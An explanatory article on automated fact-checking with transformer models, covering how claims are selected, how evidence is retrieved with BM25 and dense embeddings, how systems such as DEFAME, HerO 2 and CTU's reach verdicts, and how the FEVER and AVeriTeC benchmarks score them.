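# Automated fact-checking with transformers and the problem of fast-changing events

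## What is automated fact-checking, and where do transformers come in?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to check claims against evidence and judge whether they are true. A typical system takes a claim, searches for relevant documents and returns a verdict such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Since about 2018, researchers have built most of these systems on transformers, the kind of neural network also used in ChatGPT. The field grew out of journalism. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check public statements by hand, and the software still follows their steps in much the same order.

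### How a professional checks one claim

In a presidential debate on 29 September 2020, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) uses PolitiFact's check of this statement as its example. To test the statement, a journalist has to find the job figures for both presidencies, decide which sources to trust and compare the numbers. PolitiFact ruled it False, putting the gain under Trump at about 450,000 before the pandemic and the gain under Obama at 916,000 from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. Choosing the dates is much of the work, because other start and end points would give different numbers. PolitiFact argued that its choice gave the fairest comparison.

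One check can take from under an hour to a few days, according to *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018). Few people do this work. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports that there were 439 independent fact-checking projects worldwide in May 2024, and that the number had stopped growing.

Warren and her co-authors interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents and found that they worked in much the same way. They chose a claim, looked for evidence, settled on a verdict and wrote it up. They saw finding evidence as the core of the job, and they wanted primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data. One avoided citing news reports because the media add their own interpretation. When no document settled the matter, they asked someone. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, contacted environmental experts to find out whether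 a figure was realistic. Verdicts were usually collective. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article goes out. At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a ruling and a panel of at least three editors decides it, based on what was known when the speaker made the statement. That last rule is hard to apply when the facts change from week to week.

### The same steps in software

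Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, turned fact-checking into a task for computers. They defined it as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and split it into stages that resembled problems language researchers already knew how to work on. The stages have changed a little since then, but the general outline is the same.

The first stage is choosing claims that are both check-worthy and checkable. A claim is check-worthy if the public would want to know whether it is true, which rules out "Water is wet". It is checkable if evidence about it is available, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today". Check-worthiness also changes with the news. Guo and colleagues point out that a false claim about COVID-19 mattered more in 2021 than one about the Spanish flu. Software has done this stage fairly well for a decade. ClaimBuster, a system from the University of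 Texas at Arlington, was trained on about 20,000 hand-labelled sentences from presidential debates. *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, by Graves, reports a test on a 2016 primary debate in which more than 70% of the claims that PolitiFact and CNN chose to check were among the 20% of sentences that ClaimBuster ranked highest.

The next step is retrieval, which means finding documents or passages that bear on the claim. The software may search Wikipedia, a fixed collection of scientific abstracts or the open web. Retrieval is where automated systems differ most from professional fact-checkers. Most systems treat their sources as trustworthy, and Warren and colleagues note that they rely on secondary material such as encyclopedias and news articles, which the fact-checkers they interviewed tried not to cite. A program also cannot easily detect that no document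 contains the missing fact and that an expert should be consulted. Retrieval is still the weak point. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence that systems had retrieved with evidence that human annotators had chosen, and the accuracy of the verdicts rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

The system then gives its verdict. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because the software rarely assesses the evidence itself and can only report whether the claim agrees with it. Some datasets use journalists' finer scales, with labels like "mostly true", which are hard to reproduce. In 2013 the British chancellor, George Osborne, said that real household disposable income was rising. It had risen in the latest quarter on record and in 2012 compared with 2011, but had fallen over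 the latest four quarters compared with the four before. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated the statement half true, a verdict that depends on recognising that all three are reasonable ways to read it.

In the last stage, justification, the system explains its verdict to the reader. The weakest form of justification is a list of the retrieved passages, because a list does not show how they lead to the verdict. A fluent explanation, on the other hand, may persuade the reader without describing how the system actually reached its answer.

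### Three tasks that people confuse

Quite different programs are called fact-checkers. Thorne and Vlachos distinguish them by the evidence each one uses, which is the clearest way to tell them apart.

Some systems consult no evidence. They judge a text by its wording alone, having learned from labelled examples which phrasings tend to go with false statements. Much fake-news detection works this way, often on whole articles, and it may also pick out satire or propaganda, categories that don't depend on whether the text is true. A false claim can be worded just like a true one. For example, the 2014 dataset includes the claim that Crimea belonged to Russia until 1954, and nothing in the phrasing shows whether the year is right. Yet this approach can score well. Usmanova and her co-authors tested several systems on ClimateCheck, a dataset of social-media claims about the climate, and the best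 accuracy, 61.8%, came from a model that had seen only the claims. It beat systems that had also read evidence. They take this as a sign that the wording of the claims reveals some of the labels, a pattern specific to that dataset that would be little help with a new rumour.

Other programs match a claim to an existing fact-check. If a journalist has already checked the same statement, the software only has to find that check and return its verdict. In 2018 Graves judged this the most effective kind of automatic verification, because people still make the difficult judgements. It cannot check a claim that nobody has checked yet, and small changes in wording can matter. British fact-checkers, for example, had to rate different versions of the Brexit campaign's claim about £350 million a week differently. Language models have changed this approach little so far. *Generative Large Language Models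 in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) covers 69 papers, of which only five dealt with finding earlier fact-checks, compared with 53 on verifying claims or detecting fake news.

The remaining and most ambitious task is checking a claim against evidence. The program has to find documents about a claim it has not processed before and work out what they imply. Only this approach could in principle handle a claim about something that happened this morning.

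### Transformers, encoder models and large language models

A transformer is a neural network for processing text, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers by mixing in numbers from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. Over many layers, the numbers for a word come to reflect the passage around it, so "bank" ends up with different values beside "river" than beside "loan". In fact-checking, a transformer can take a claim and a piece of evidence as a single input, so the values for "700,000" in the claim can take into account the "450,000" in the evidence.

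An encoder model is a transformer that reads text and outputs a label or a score. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known example. Google first trained it to fill in words removed from ordinary text, and in doing so it learned general patterns of the language. Other researchers could then train it further, on a few thousand labelled claims, to score each possible verdict. Such a model is small and fast, but it can only give the labels it has learned, and it does not explain them.

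A large language model, or LLM, is a transformer trained to generate text, one token after another. It can carry out many tasks described in a prompt, usually without further training. Several recent works use a single LLM for the whole fact-checking process. In one of them, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model breaks a complex claim into smaller ones, finds and summarises evidence on them, and writes a justification along with the verdict. However, an LLM can also generate fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations, and a fact-checker that does this does more harm than good.

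Whichever kind of model gives the verdict, it generally judges entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Manufacturing gained 450,000 jobs" entails "manufacturing gained jobs", contradicts "manufacturing gained exactly 700,000 jobs" and leaves open whether wages rose. These relations correspond to the verdicts supported, refuted and not enough evidence. Researchers had studied entailment for years before anyone applied it to fact-checking, but they had always supplied both texts. Vlachos and Riedel observed that a fact-checking system has to find one of them. Entailment also depends only on the texts, not on the current state of the world, so a model can reason perfectly about last month's case count and still return an outdated verdict.

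An LLM could skip the search and answer from memory, since it learns many facts in training. But its knowledge stops at the training cut-off, the date when its training data ends. Encoder models have the same limit. The text that BERT learned from in 2018, for example, does not contain the word COVID-19. The usual remedy for LLMs is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first retrieves relevant text and then gives it to the model with the claim. *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* (Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many systems that now work this way and gives one reason for doing so, which is that a model on its own may rely on obsolete information. But RAG depends on what the system retrieves, and it does not always help. On ClimateCheck, Usmanova and colleagues found that LLMs were less accurate with evidence from a simple keyword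 search than with the claim alone.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of claims with known verdicts. Suppose a checker produces the invented results below on a benchmark of 100 claims.

| Label | Claims that deserve it | Claims that received it | Received it correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
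| Refuted | 70 | 75 | 63 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Supported | 20 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Not enough evidence | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that received the right label, here 78 out of 100. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label. Precision is the share of claims given a label that deserved it, which for "refuted" is 63 out of 75. Recall is the share of claims deserving the label that received it, which for "refuted" is 63 out of 70. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over the labels, here 0.60.

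The same checker scores 78% on accuracy but 0.60 on macro F1, mostly because of the bottom row. Rare labels hardly affect accuracy but count as much as common ones in macro F1. A program that answered "refuted" every time would reach 70% accuracy on these claims, with a macro F1 of only 0.27. Gaps of this size occur in practice, and Usmanova and her co-authors warn that uneven labels can separate the two scores by up to 20 points for a single model. The bottom row matters most for claims about recent events, since "not enough evidence" is often the correct answer at first.

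These measures score an answer only as right or wrong, so a lucky guess gets full credit. In *Hallucination to Truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) criticize all such scores for ignoring how the system reached its answer.

### A short history

The first proposals to automate fact-checking date from around 2010 and came out of research on computational journalism. For their 2014 dataset, Vlachos and Riedel examined 221 published fact-checks and kept 106, excluding claims about the future and claims whose evidence was not online, among others. That was far too few to train a neural network. Interest and funding grew after the 2016 American election, and in 2018 the FEVER dataset supplied many claims for systems to check against Wikipedia. Early neural systems such as DeClarE used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in sequence. BERT then improved results markedly, as *Context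 Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) recounts, and later systems, including GEAR and KGAT, got better at combining several pieces of evidence. LLMs with search followed in the 2020s. In some of the newest designs, such as FIRE, the model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise searches again.

In 2018, Vlachos told Graves that PolitiFact and Full Fact did things he did not expect to be able to automate for at least five or ten years. Fact-checkers were more doubtful. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports on Full Fact's interviews with staff at 24 organisations, most of whom did not believe that tools for automatic verdicts would come into use in the foreseeable future. They wanted help with finding claims and handling tips from readers.

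Researchers have since begun to automate the last step too, which is writing the full article. CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking systems, added this task in 2026. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, explains that the system receives a claim, the verdict and the source documents, and must write an article that agrees with the one by professional fact-checkers and cites its sources correctly. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) report in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that in the organisers' earlier tests, articles by LLMs fell well short of those by experts, mainly because the models failed to build a coherent argument from the evidence to the verdict.

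## How does a current system get from a claim to a verdict?

In November 2020 Morgan Griffith, a member of the US Congress, claimed that the USA had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this claim to introduce AVeriTeC, a benchmark of 5,783 claims that fact-checking organisations had already checked. Human annotators recorded the evidence as three questions with answers. Gross US greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 12%, from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators' verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a label that AVeriTeC adds to the usual three. It covers claims with evidence both for and against them, and claims that are true only if one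 leaves something out.

The third fact causes most of the difficulty. A system that found only the figures for 2007 and 2017 could reasonably return "supported".

AVeriTeC is also the basis of a yearly competition, in which most teams search a knowledge store instead of the live web. For each claim, the organisers ran many Google searches, limited to pages older than the claim, and saved the results. They added decoys by searching for altered versions of the claim with other names, dates or events. The average claim has 955 documents of about 6,000 tokens each, or nearly 6 million tokens. Retrieval has to reduce these to somewhere between a few pages and a few dozen.

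### Writing the search questions

The simplest query is the claim itself. It works badly here, because a table of national emissions for 2007 need not contain the words "succeeded" or "reducing". Most systems therefore have an LLM write questions first, such as what total US emissions were in 2007, and then search for the answers. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, many of the top teams in 2024 found this step essential for good retrieval. A small model can do it. The runner-up, a team called HUMANE from Soongsil University in South Korea, wrote its questions with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and kept a 70-billion-parameter model for the verdicts. (Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts in training.)

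For the search, HUMANE's system HerO prompts an LLM to write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and adds them to the query (*HerO at AVeriTeC*, 2024). Any wrong figures in these articles matter little, because an article only has to resemble a real one closely enough to match it, with phrases like "million metric tons". However, the LLM's own assumptions can steer the search. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that bias in HerO's imaginary articles substantially changed which evidence the system retrieved.

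Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), search with the claim alone. In *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, they argue that this introduces less noise than searching with generated queries. Their LLM writes its questions after it has the sources. The drawback is that the questions can then cover little beyond what the search found. If the search finds no passage about 2018, for example, nothing prompts the model to ask about that year.

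### Ranking passages by keyword

BM25 is a formula for ranking texts by the words they share with a query. Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed it in the 1990s, and it is still in wide use. For a query Q and a passage D, it adds up a score for each word q in the query:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × [f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1)] ÷ [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ L)]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the length of the passage and L is the average length of all passages. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, a measure of how rare the word is. If n(q) of the N passages contain it, then

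IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) ÷ (n(q) + 0.5)]

A rare word counts for more than a common one. Each repetition of a word adds less to a passage's score, and a long passage needs more matches than a short one to reach the same score.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 passages, of which 400 contain "emissions" and 10 contain "succeeded". The IDF is 0.92 for "emissions" and 4.56 for "succeeded". In a passage of average length, ten occurrences of "emissions" add 1.80 to the score, while a single "succeeded" adds 4.56. Searching for the claim word for word would thus favour passages that contain "succeeded", whatever their subject. A question about total emissions in 2007 avoids the problem because the right document probably contains every word in it.

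BM25 needs no training and is very fast, but it only matches exact words. A passage reporting that "CO2 output fell" shares no word with Griffith's claim. Even so, the team with the best retrieval results in 2024, Dunamu-ml, used BM25 as its only retriever. Part of its advantage may have come from its own software for extracting text from PDFs and transcripts from YouTube videos, since the standard knowledge store had many gaps and no ranking method can find missing text. Another team, Papelo, found that for 297 of the 500 development claims, the organisers' software had failed to capture at least one of the annotators' documents.

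### Ranking passages by meaning

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model, usually a transformer, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often about a thousand of them. Training adjusts the model until texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

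The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. "CO2 output fell" now scores well against the claim.

A passage saying "CO2 output rose" gets a high similarity score for the claim "emissions fell", because both are about the same thing. This is useful because fact-checking needs evidence for and against a claim. But the score does not show whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim, and it does not directly account for the passage's date.

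Embedding models also limit how much text they can take in, and the one CTU chose accepts at most 512 tokens. When the team first gave it whole documents, it covered almost nothing of the longest ones, some of which ran to hundreds of thousands of characters. These were often laws, technical documentation or transcripts in PDF form, the primary sources that a professional would scroll through. Ullrich and colleagues therefore cut every document into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and stored each chunk with the ones before and after it, so that the LLM would later receive the passage in context.

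The amount of text retrieved at a time makes a large difference to how much of the evidence a system finds. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared several sizes using an embedding model that accepts longer inputs. The ten best sentences covered 37% of the reference evidence, while the ten best whole documents covered 52%. Some of that gain is due to ten documents containing far more text than ten sentences.

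### Reranking

Many systems combine the two methods, using BM25 to shrink the pool and then vectors to rank what remains. A claim could have tens of thousands of chunks, and computing a vector for each takes time, so CTU's 2024 system used BM25 to keep between 2,000 and 6,000 per claim. Even then, it took about 40 seconds per claim on the development set.

A more thorough method is to rerank the passages with a cross-encoder, an encoder model that reads the claim and a passage together and outputs a relevance score. It can compare the two texts word by word, which is impossible once each has become a separate vector. However, the model has to run again for every pair of claim and passage. CTU considered a cross-encoder but kept to vectors because they were faster and the team could reuse them across experiments.

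A different problem is repetition. The ten passages most similar to Griffith's claim might all be news reports of the same fall in emissions. To prevent this, CTU reranks with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998. The system picks passages one at a time, and at each step it takes the passage with the highest value of

λ × Sim(passage, claim) − (1 − λ) × (highest Sim to any passage already picked)

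where Sim is cosine similarity and CTU sets λ to 0.75. Suppose that the system has already picked a report on the decline up to 2017. A second report on it has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.95 to the first report, so it scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. A passage about the rise in 2018 is less similar to the claim, at 0.72, but has only 0.60 in common with the first report. It scores 0.54 − 0.15 = 0.39 and goes in. CTU's system fetches 40 chunks in this way and keeps 10.

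### From evidence to a verdict

In older designs, an encoder model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a set of rules combines the results. This works poorly when the verdict depends on comparing pieces of evidence. In the greenhouse claim, for example, neither the 2007 figure nor the 2017 figure supports or refutes the claim on its own. Newer systems give an LLM all the evidence at once. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that every team in the 2026 competition did this.

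CTU's prompt is typical of the simpler systems. Following it, the LLM writes up to ten questions that cover the facts needed to check the claim, and answers each one from the numbered sources, citing them by number. It then rates each of the four possible verdicts from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and names the most likely one. Because the verdict comes last, it can depend on the answers already written.

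The correct label for Griffith's claim, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", is the hardest for systems to predict. Ullrich and colleagues got F1 scores near zero on it with several prototypes. They also trained a separate model just to detect cherry-picking, but it failed to learn the task, probably because fewer than 7% of the training claims carry the label. Papelo barred its model from using the two rare labels, including this one, because the model predicted them too often. That may be sensible in a competition where about two-thirds of the claims are false, but it guarantees a wrong answer on a claim like Griffith's.

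### Three ways to put the steps together

The organisers' baseline for 2024 is a chain of small models. BM25 picks the 100 sentences most similar to the claim. BLOOM, an early open LLM with 7 billion parameters, writes a question for each sentence, guided by ten similar examples from the training data. A BERT model reranks the resulting question-answer pairs, and another BERT model gives a verdict based on the top three. Each step loses information. BM25 passes on sentences without their context, and if the pair about the rise in 2018 ranks fourth, the final model never receives it.

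The second design gives most of the steps to one large LLM and calls it many times. InFact, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, won the 2024 competition this way. It writes ten questions, plans searches for each, reads up to five results, answers the questions and then gives a verdict. InFact is an adaptation of DEFAME, a more general system by the same group, which Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), in *DEFAME*, describe in six stages:

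1. The LLM plans which searches to run, given the claim and what it has found so far.
2. The software runs them, leaving out fact-checking sites and pages newer than the claim.
3. The LLM summarises the useful results and adds them to a running report.
4. It reasons through the claim step by step and marks any gaps.
5. It chooses a verdict. If that is "not enough information", the process returns to the first stage, for up to three rounds in all.
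6. It writes a short justification with links.

HUMANE's HerO 2 also has many steps but uses only open models, in keeping with the 2025 rules, which allowed one graphics card and an average of one minute per claim. An 8-billion-parameter model writes the imaginary fact-check, and the system retrieves ten whole documents. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, condenses each document to a paragraph, writes a question about it and rewrites the paragraph as an answer. The rewriting seems to matter, since with ten documents, summarising alone reduced coverage of the reference evidence from 52% to 49%, while turning the summaries into answers raised it to 56%. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, then gives the verdict. The team lowered the precision of its parameters to four bits each to fit it on the card.

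CTU's systems are much simpler by comparison. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes one that retrieves 40 chunks, narrows them to 10 with MMR and passes these to Qwen3 14B with their surrounding text. The input can reach 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages. The model then produces the questions, answers and verdict in a single call. This system beat HerO 2 and every other entry in 2025, which surprised its developers. They attribute the result mainly to the amount of text the model received, since even the organisers' more elaborate baseline worked with separate sentences. They also note that using a single call left time for a fairly large model. Letting the model write out long reasoning before its answer made little difference to the score.

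| System | Search | Model for the verdict | Hardware | Time per claim | Model fee per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 baseline, by Schlichtkrull and colleagues | BM25 over sentences | BERT | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| DEFAME, by Braun and colleagues | Web and image search, up to three rounds | GPT-4o | mainly OpenAI's servers | 4 min 14 s | $0.13 |
| HerO 2, by Yoon and colleagues | Vectors, whole documents | Qwen3 32B | one A10G card | 29 s | none |
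| CTU 2025, by Ullrich and Drchal | Vectors and MMR | Qwen3 14B | one A10 card | 54 s | none |

DEFAME's figures come from claims with images, which need more work than text alone. With the cheaper GPT-4o mini, DEFAME cost less than a cent per claim but was less accurate. CTU's 2024 system, which used GPT-4o, cost 4 cents per claim with OpenAI's discount for delayed processing and 8 cents without it. All of these costs are far below a professional's wages. But Braun and colleagues add that DEFAME's output does not yet match that of human fact-checkers, and that checking millions of social media posts a day would still be expensive.

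The times for HerO 2 and CTU's 2025 system depend on work done in advance. Both teams had already computed vectors for the whole knowledge store, and the HerO 2 team had also summarised the documents. Nobody can prepare a store for a claim about something that happened an hour ago, so a live system has to search for, download and process pages while the user waits, as DEFAME does.

### Splitting a claim into parts

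Trump's statement about manufacturing jobs contained two claims, one about his own record and one about Obama and Biden's. Many systems check such claims separately. *CREDENCE* (2026) reviews several, including ProgramFC, which breaks a claim into sub-questions, finds evidence for each and combines the answers with a small program. The strongest reason for splitting is that a model may otherwise accept the whole claim on evidence for half of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly when its system did not split a complex statement.

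In several experiments, however, splitting claims did not improve performance. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of models that check statements against a given document, split claims into two to four parts. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, while time and cost rose two- to fourfold. In *DecMetrics* (2025), performance fell slightly. Its system accepted a claim only if it could confirm every part, and some parts were minor details that were hard to verify. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) split claims about numbers into yes/no questions and found that accuracy fell, mainly because questions about side issues drew the model's reasoning away from the central fact. The best degree of splitting also depends on the model that checks the parts, according to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025).

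This is partly because errors compound across the parts of a claim. If a checker is right about each part 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all parts of a four-part claim right only 66% of the time.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers the best explanation so far for the mixed results of splitting claims. The study used 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, with news articles published within two days of each event as evidence. The researchers split the claims into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence sentences relevant to each part. Splitting clearly helped when the model received each part with the sentences marked for it. When the model received the same full set of articles with every part, splitting did not help and often did harm. The same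 was true on two other datasets, one of them about COVID-19. Mistakes about the parts carried over into the final verdict, but a cautious "unverified" did much less damage than a confident wrong label.

In the favourable result, people matched the evidence to the parts of the claim, and the best scores also depended on people labelling those parts correctly. An automatic system has neither advantage, so splitting is most likely to help where retrieval is already good. Writing several search questions is a safer way to get some of the same benefit, because a poor question wastes a search but need not affect the verdict.

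### Searching more than once

The third question about Griffith's claim, whether emissions rose after 2017, only makes sense to someone who already knows that the second answer was a figure for 2017. This is a reason to search in rounds, with each round building on the last. Three teams in the 2024 competition reported that doing so helped. When Braun and colleagues limited DEFAME to one round, its accuracy fell from 59% to 48% on one benchmark and from 70% to 63% on another, but by only one point on a third, which consists of captioned images.

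DEFAME searches again only if the verdict is "not enough information", so it can stop too early. After finding the totals for 2007 and 2017, for example, it could return "supported" without finding the rise in 2018. Allowing more rounds helps only with claims that still look unresolved. Braun and colleagues list premature judgement among the five common causes in the 119 errors they examined.

CTU's success with a single search suggests that a large enough batch of varied sources can sometimes replace extra rounds. The 2026 competition did not settle whether extra rounds are needed. The winner and the fifth-place team searched in rounds, while the runner-up searched once and finished within a point of the winner. Cao and colleagues point out that no team ran a controlled comparison, and they leave open whether systems need to write questions or turn the evidence into answers. The runner-up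 saved a great deal of time and lost little accuracy when it removed its answering step.

### Claims with images

The 2026 competition was about claims that combine text with pictures. A common trick is to attach a genuine photograph to the wrong event, so the system has to find out where the picture came from. The main tool is reverse image search, which returns web pages containing the same image or a similar one.

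CTU added image search to its existing design. Ullrich and Drchal (2026), in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, send each picture to Google Lens, discard pages that appear to be newer than the claim and keep the text of up to nine others. GPT-5.1 then receives these texts, the passages from the ordinary text search, the claim and its pictures, and produces its whole output in one call, which costs 1.3 cents on average. An image search costs another 0.3 cents. Downloading the pages can cost more than the call, since a commercial service can add up to 5 cents per image. Free software can also download them, but the winning team, again HUMANE, found that it sometimes saved only menus and cookie notices. HUMANE used an automated browser instead and obtained 24% more text about the claims and 16% more about the images.

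Image search also misses some evidence, because Facebook and Instagram block automated downloads and Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or graphic pictures. When it works, it can settle a claim that a model could not judge from memory. In an example from Braun and colleagues, a photograph was said to show the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after being shot. GPT-4o without search rejected the claim for lack of evidence. DEFAME found reports by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera that Fico had been shot on 15 May 2024. It returned "supported", even though its tool for guessing where a photograph was taken had suggested Poland or the Czech Republic.

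### Can readers trust the explanations?

CTU justifies its verdicts with a list of questions and answers, each with a source number that the software turns back into a web address. DEFAME keeps its full report and has the LLM summarize it at the end. An LLM writes both justifications, so they may contain information that is not in the sources.

The organisers of the 2024 competition first used an entailment model to test whether each answer followed from the document cited for it. The model labelled about 80% of the answers neutral, probably because the documents were far longer than the texts it was trained on. The organisers then checked by hand 20 answers from each of the top four systems, drawn at random from those the model had not marked as supported. InFact had copied all its answers from its sources, so none of them could be invented. For the others, the documents supported 19 of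 HUMANE's 20 answers, 17 of CTU's and 12 of Dunamu-ml's. Most of the errors came from the question-answering step, for instance when it took a snippet out of context.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the systems were reliable. That is fair for HUMANE and CTU but generous for Dunamu-ml, since eight of its twenty answers lacked support. The sample was small and excluded answers that had passed the automatic test, so the share of all answers with support was probably somewhat higher. CTU's own review of 20 claims found that answers the system presented as exact extracts sometimes differed slightly from the source. A program could catch this by searching the source for the quoted words.

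An answer can also be faithful to its source and still mislead. For example, the documents fully support the answer "US emissions fell between 2007 and 2017", but on its own it gives the wrong impression of Griffith's claim. CTU's team noticed that the system often took most of its answers to a claim from a single source, and that it tended to use newspapers where the annotators preferred official sites.

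Readers cannot easily judge any of this from the writing. Braun and colleagues collected 185 human ratings of explanations for 36 claims, some written by DEFAME and some by GPT-4o without search. People found both sets equally coherent but rated DEFAME's higher for completeness, meaning whether the evidence given was enough to reach the verdict.

It is harder to tell whether the stated evidence produced the verdict. In systems that write questions and answers in one step, as CTU's does, Cao and colleagues could not determine whether the answers came from the retrieved text or from the model's memory. In the study of bias in HerO, the verdicts stayed surprisingly stable even when the retrieved evidence changed a great deal. The different documents may all have supported the same conclusion, but the same pattern would appear if the model based its verdict largely on the claim alone. In that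 case, readers could learn little from the listed sources about how the system reached its verdict.

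## How are these systems scored, and what do they score now?

A fact-checking system can reach the right verdict from poor evidence, or from none, so the main benchmarks give credit for a verdict only if the system also returns suitable evidence. This is a stricter test than accuracy alone, but scores depend on how the organisers judge the evidence, and they have changed their method more than once.

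### FEVER and the joint score

FEVER, released in 2018, set the pattern for later benchmarks. Crowd workers wrote its claims by rewording or altering sentences from Wikipedia, which was also the only source of evidence. FEVER introduced the now-standard labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info", as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* recounts. For a supported or refuted claim, a system earned a point only if it both gave the right label and returned the sentences that annotators had recorded as evidence. For "not enough info", the right label was sufficient. A program could check both labels and evidence exactly because every sentence had a known place in a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

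In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) object that claims written from Wikipedia for a dataset poorly represent the rumours and speeches that fact-checkers deal with. They also criticise two datasets of real claims. LIAR has no recorded evidence, so it cannot be used to measure retrieval. MultiFC has evidence, but software collected it, and nobody confirmed that it was enough to settle the claims.

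### How annotators built AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC was meant to fix these problems. Its first release had 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and the organisers of the 2024 competition added 1,215 newer ones, for a total of 5,783.

For each entry, one annotator took the main claim from a published fact-check, recorded its date and speaker, and rewrote it so that it made sense on its own. A second wrote questions about the claim, answered them using the fact-check and the web, and chose one of the four verdicts. A third saw only the claim, questions and answers, and also chose a verdict. If the two verdicts matched, the claim went into the dataset. Otherwise, two more people repeated the second and third steps, and the organisers dropped the claim if those two also disagreed. For the 2024 additions, the organisers started with 2,000 articles and ended with 1,215 claims.

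This procedure makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes claims that careful readers of the same evidence disagree about. Such claims are probably common in the first days of a news event.

All the evidence had to be available on the web before the claim was made. But the annotators had the finished fact-check while they searched, so the reference evidence is what someone could have found at the time if they had already known what to look for.

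About 64% of the claims in the 2024 test set are labelled "refuted", 21% "supported", 9% "not enough evidence" and 5% "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". These labels reflect only what the annotators' evidence shows, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn against using the dataset to design fully automated content moderation.

### The 2024 score, step by step

Hundreds of web pages may report the same emissions figure, so a program cannot score a system by checking whether it returned one particular sentence. In 2024 the organisers compared wording using METEOR, a measure from machine translation research. It rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 and counts synonyms and related word forms as matches.

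A program first pairs the system's questions and answers with the annotators'. Each item can belong to only one pair, and the program looks for the pairing with the highest total, using a method from 1955 called the Hungarian algorithm. The evidence score u is then

u = (1 ÷ |Y|) × max Σ METEOR(ŷ, y)

where Y is the set of reference question-answer pairs, |Y| is their number, and the sum runs over each reference item y and the system's item ŷ matched with it. If u is at least 0.25, the claim scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If u is lower, the claim scores 0 whatever the verdict. The final result, called the AVeriTeC score, is the average over all claims.

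Griffith's claim about greenhouse emissions has three reference answers. Suppose a system's best matches with them score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The average is 0.30, so the evidence passes and the verdict counts. With matches of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.23, and the system gets no credit even if its verdict is right. The formula weights all three answers equally, so the evidence in the first case would pass even if the 0.1 match were for the answer about the rise in 2018, on which the correct verdict depends.

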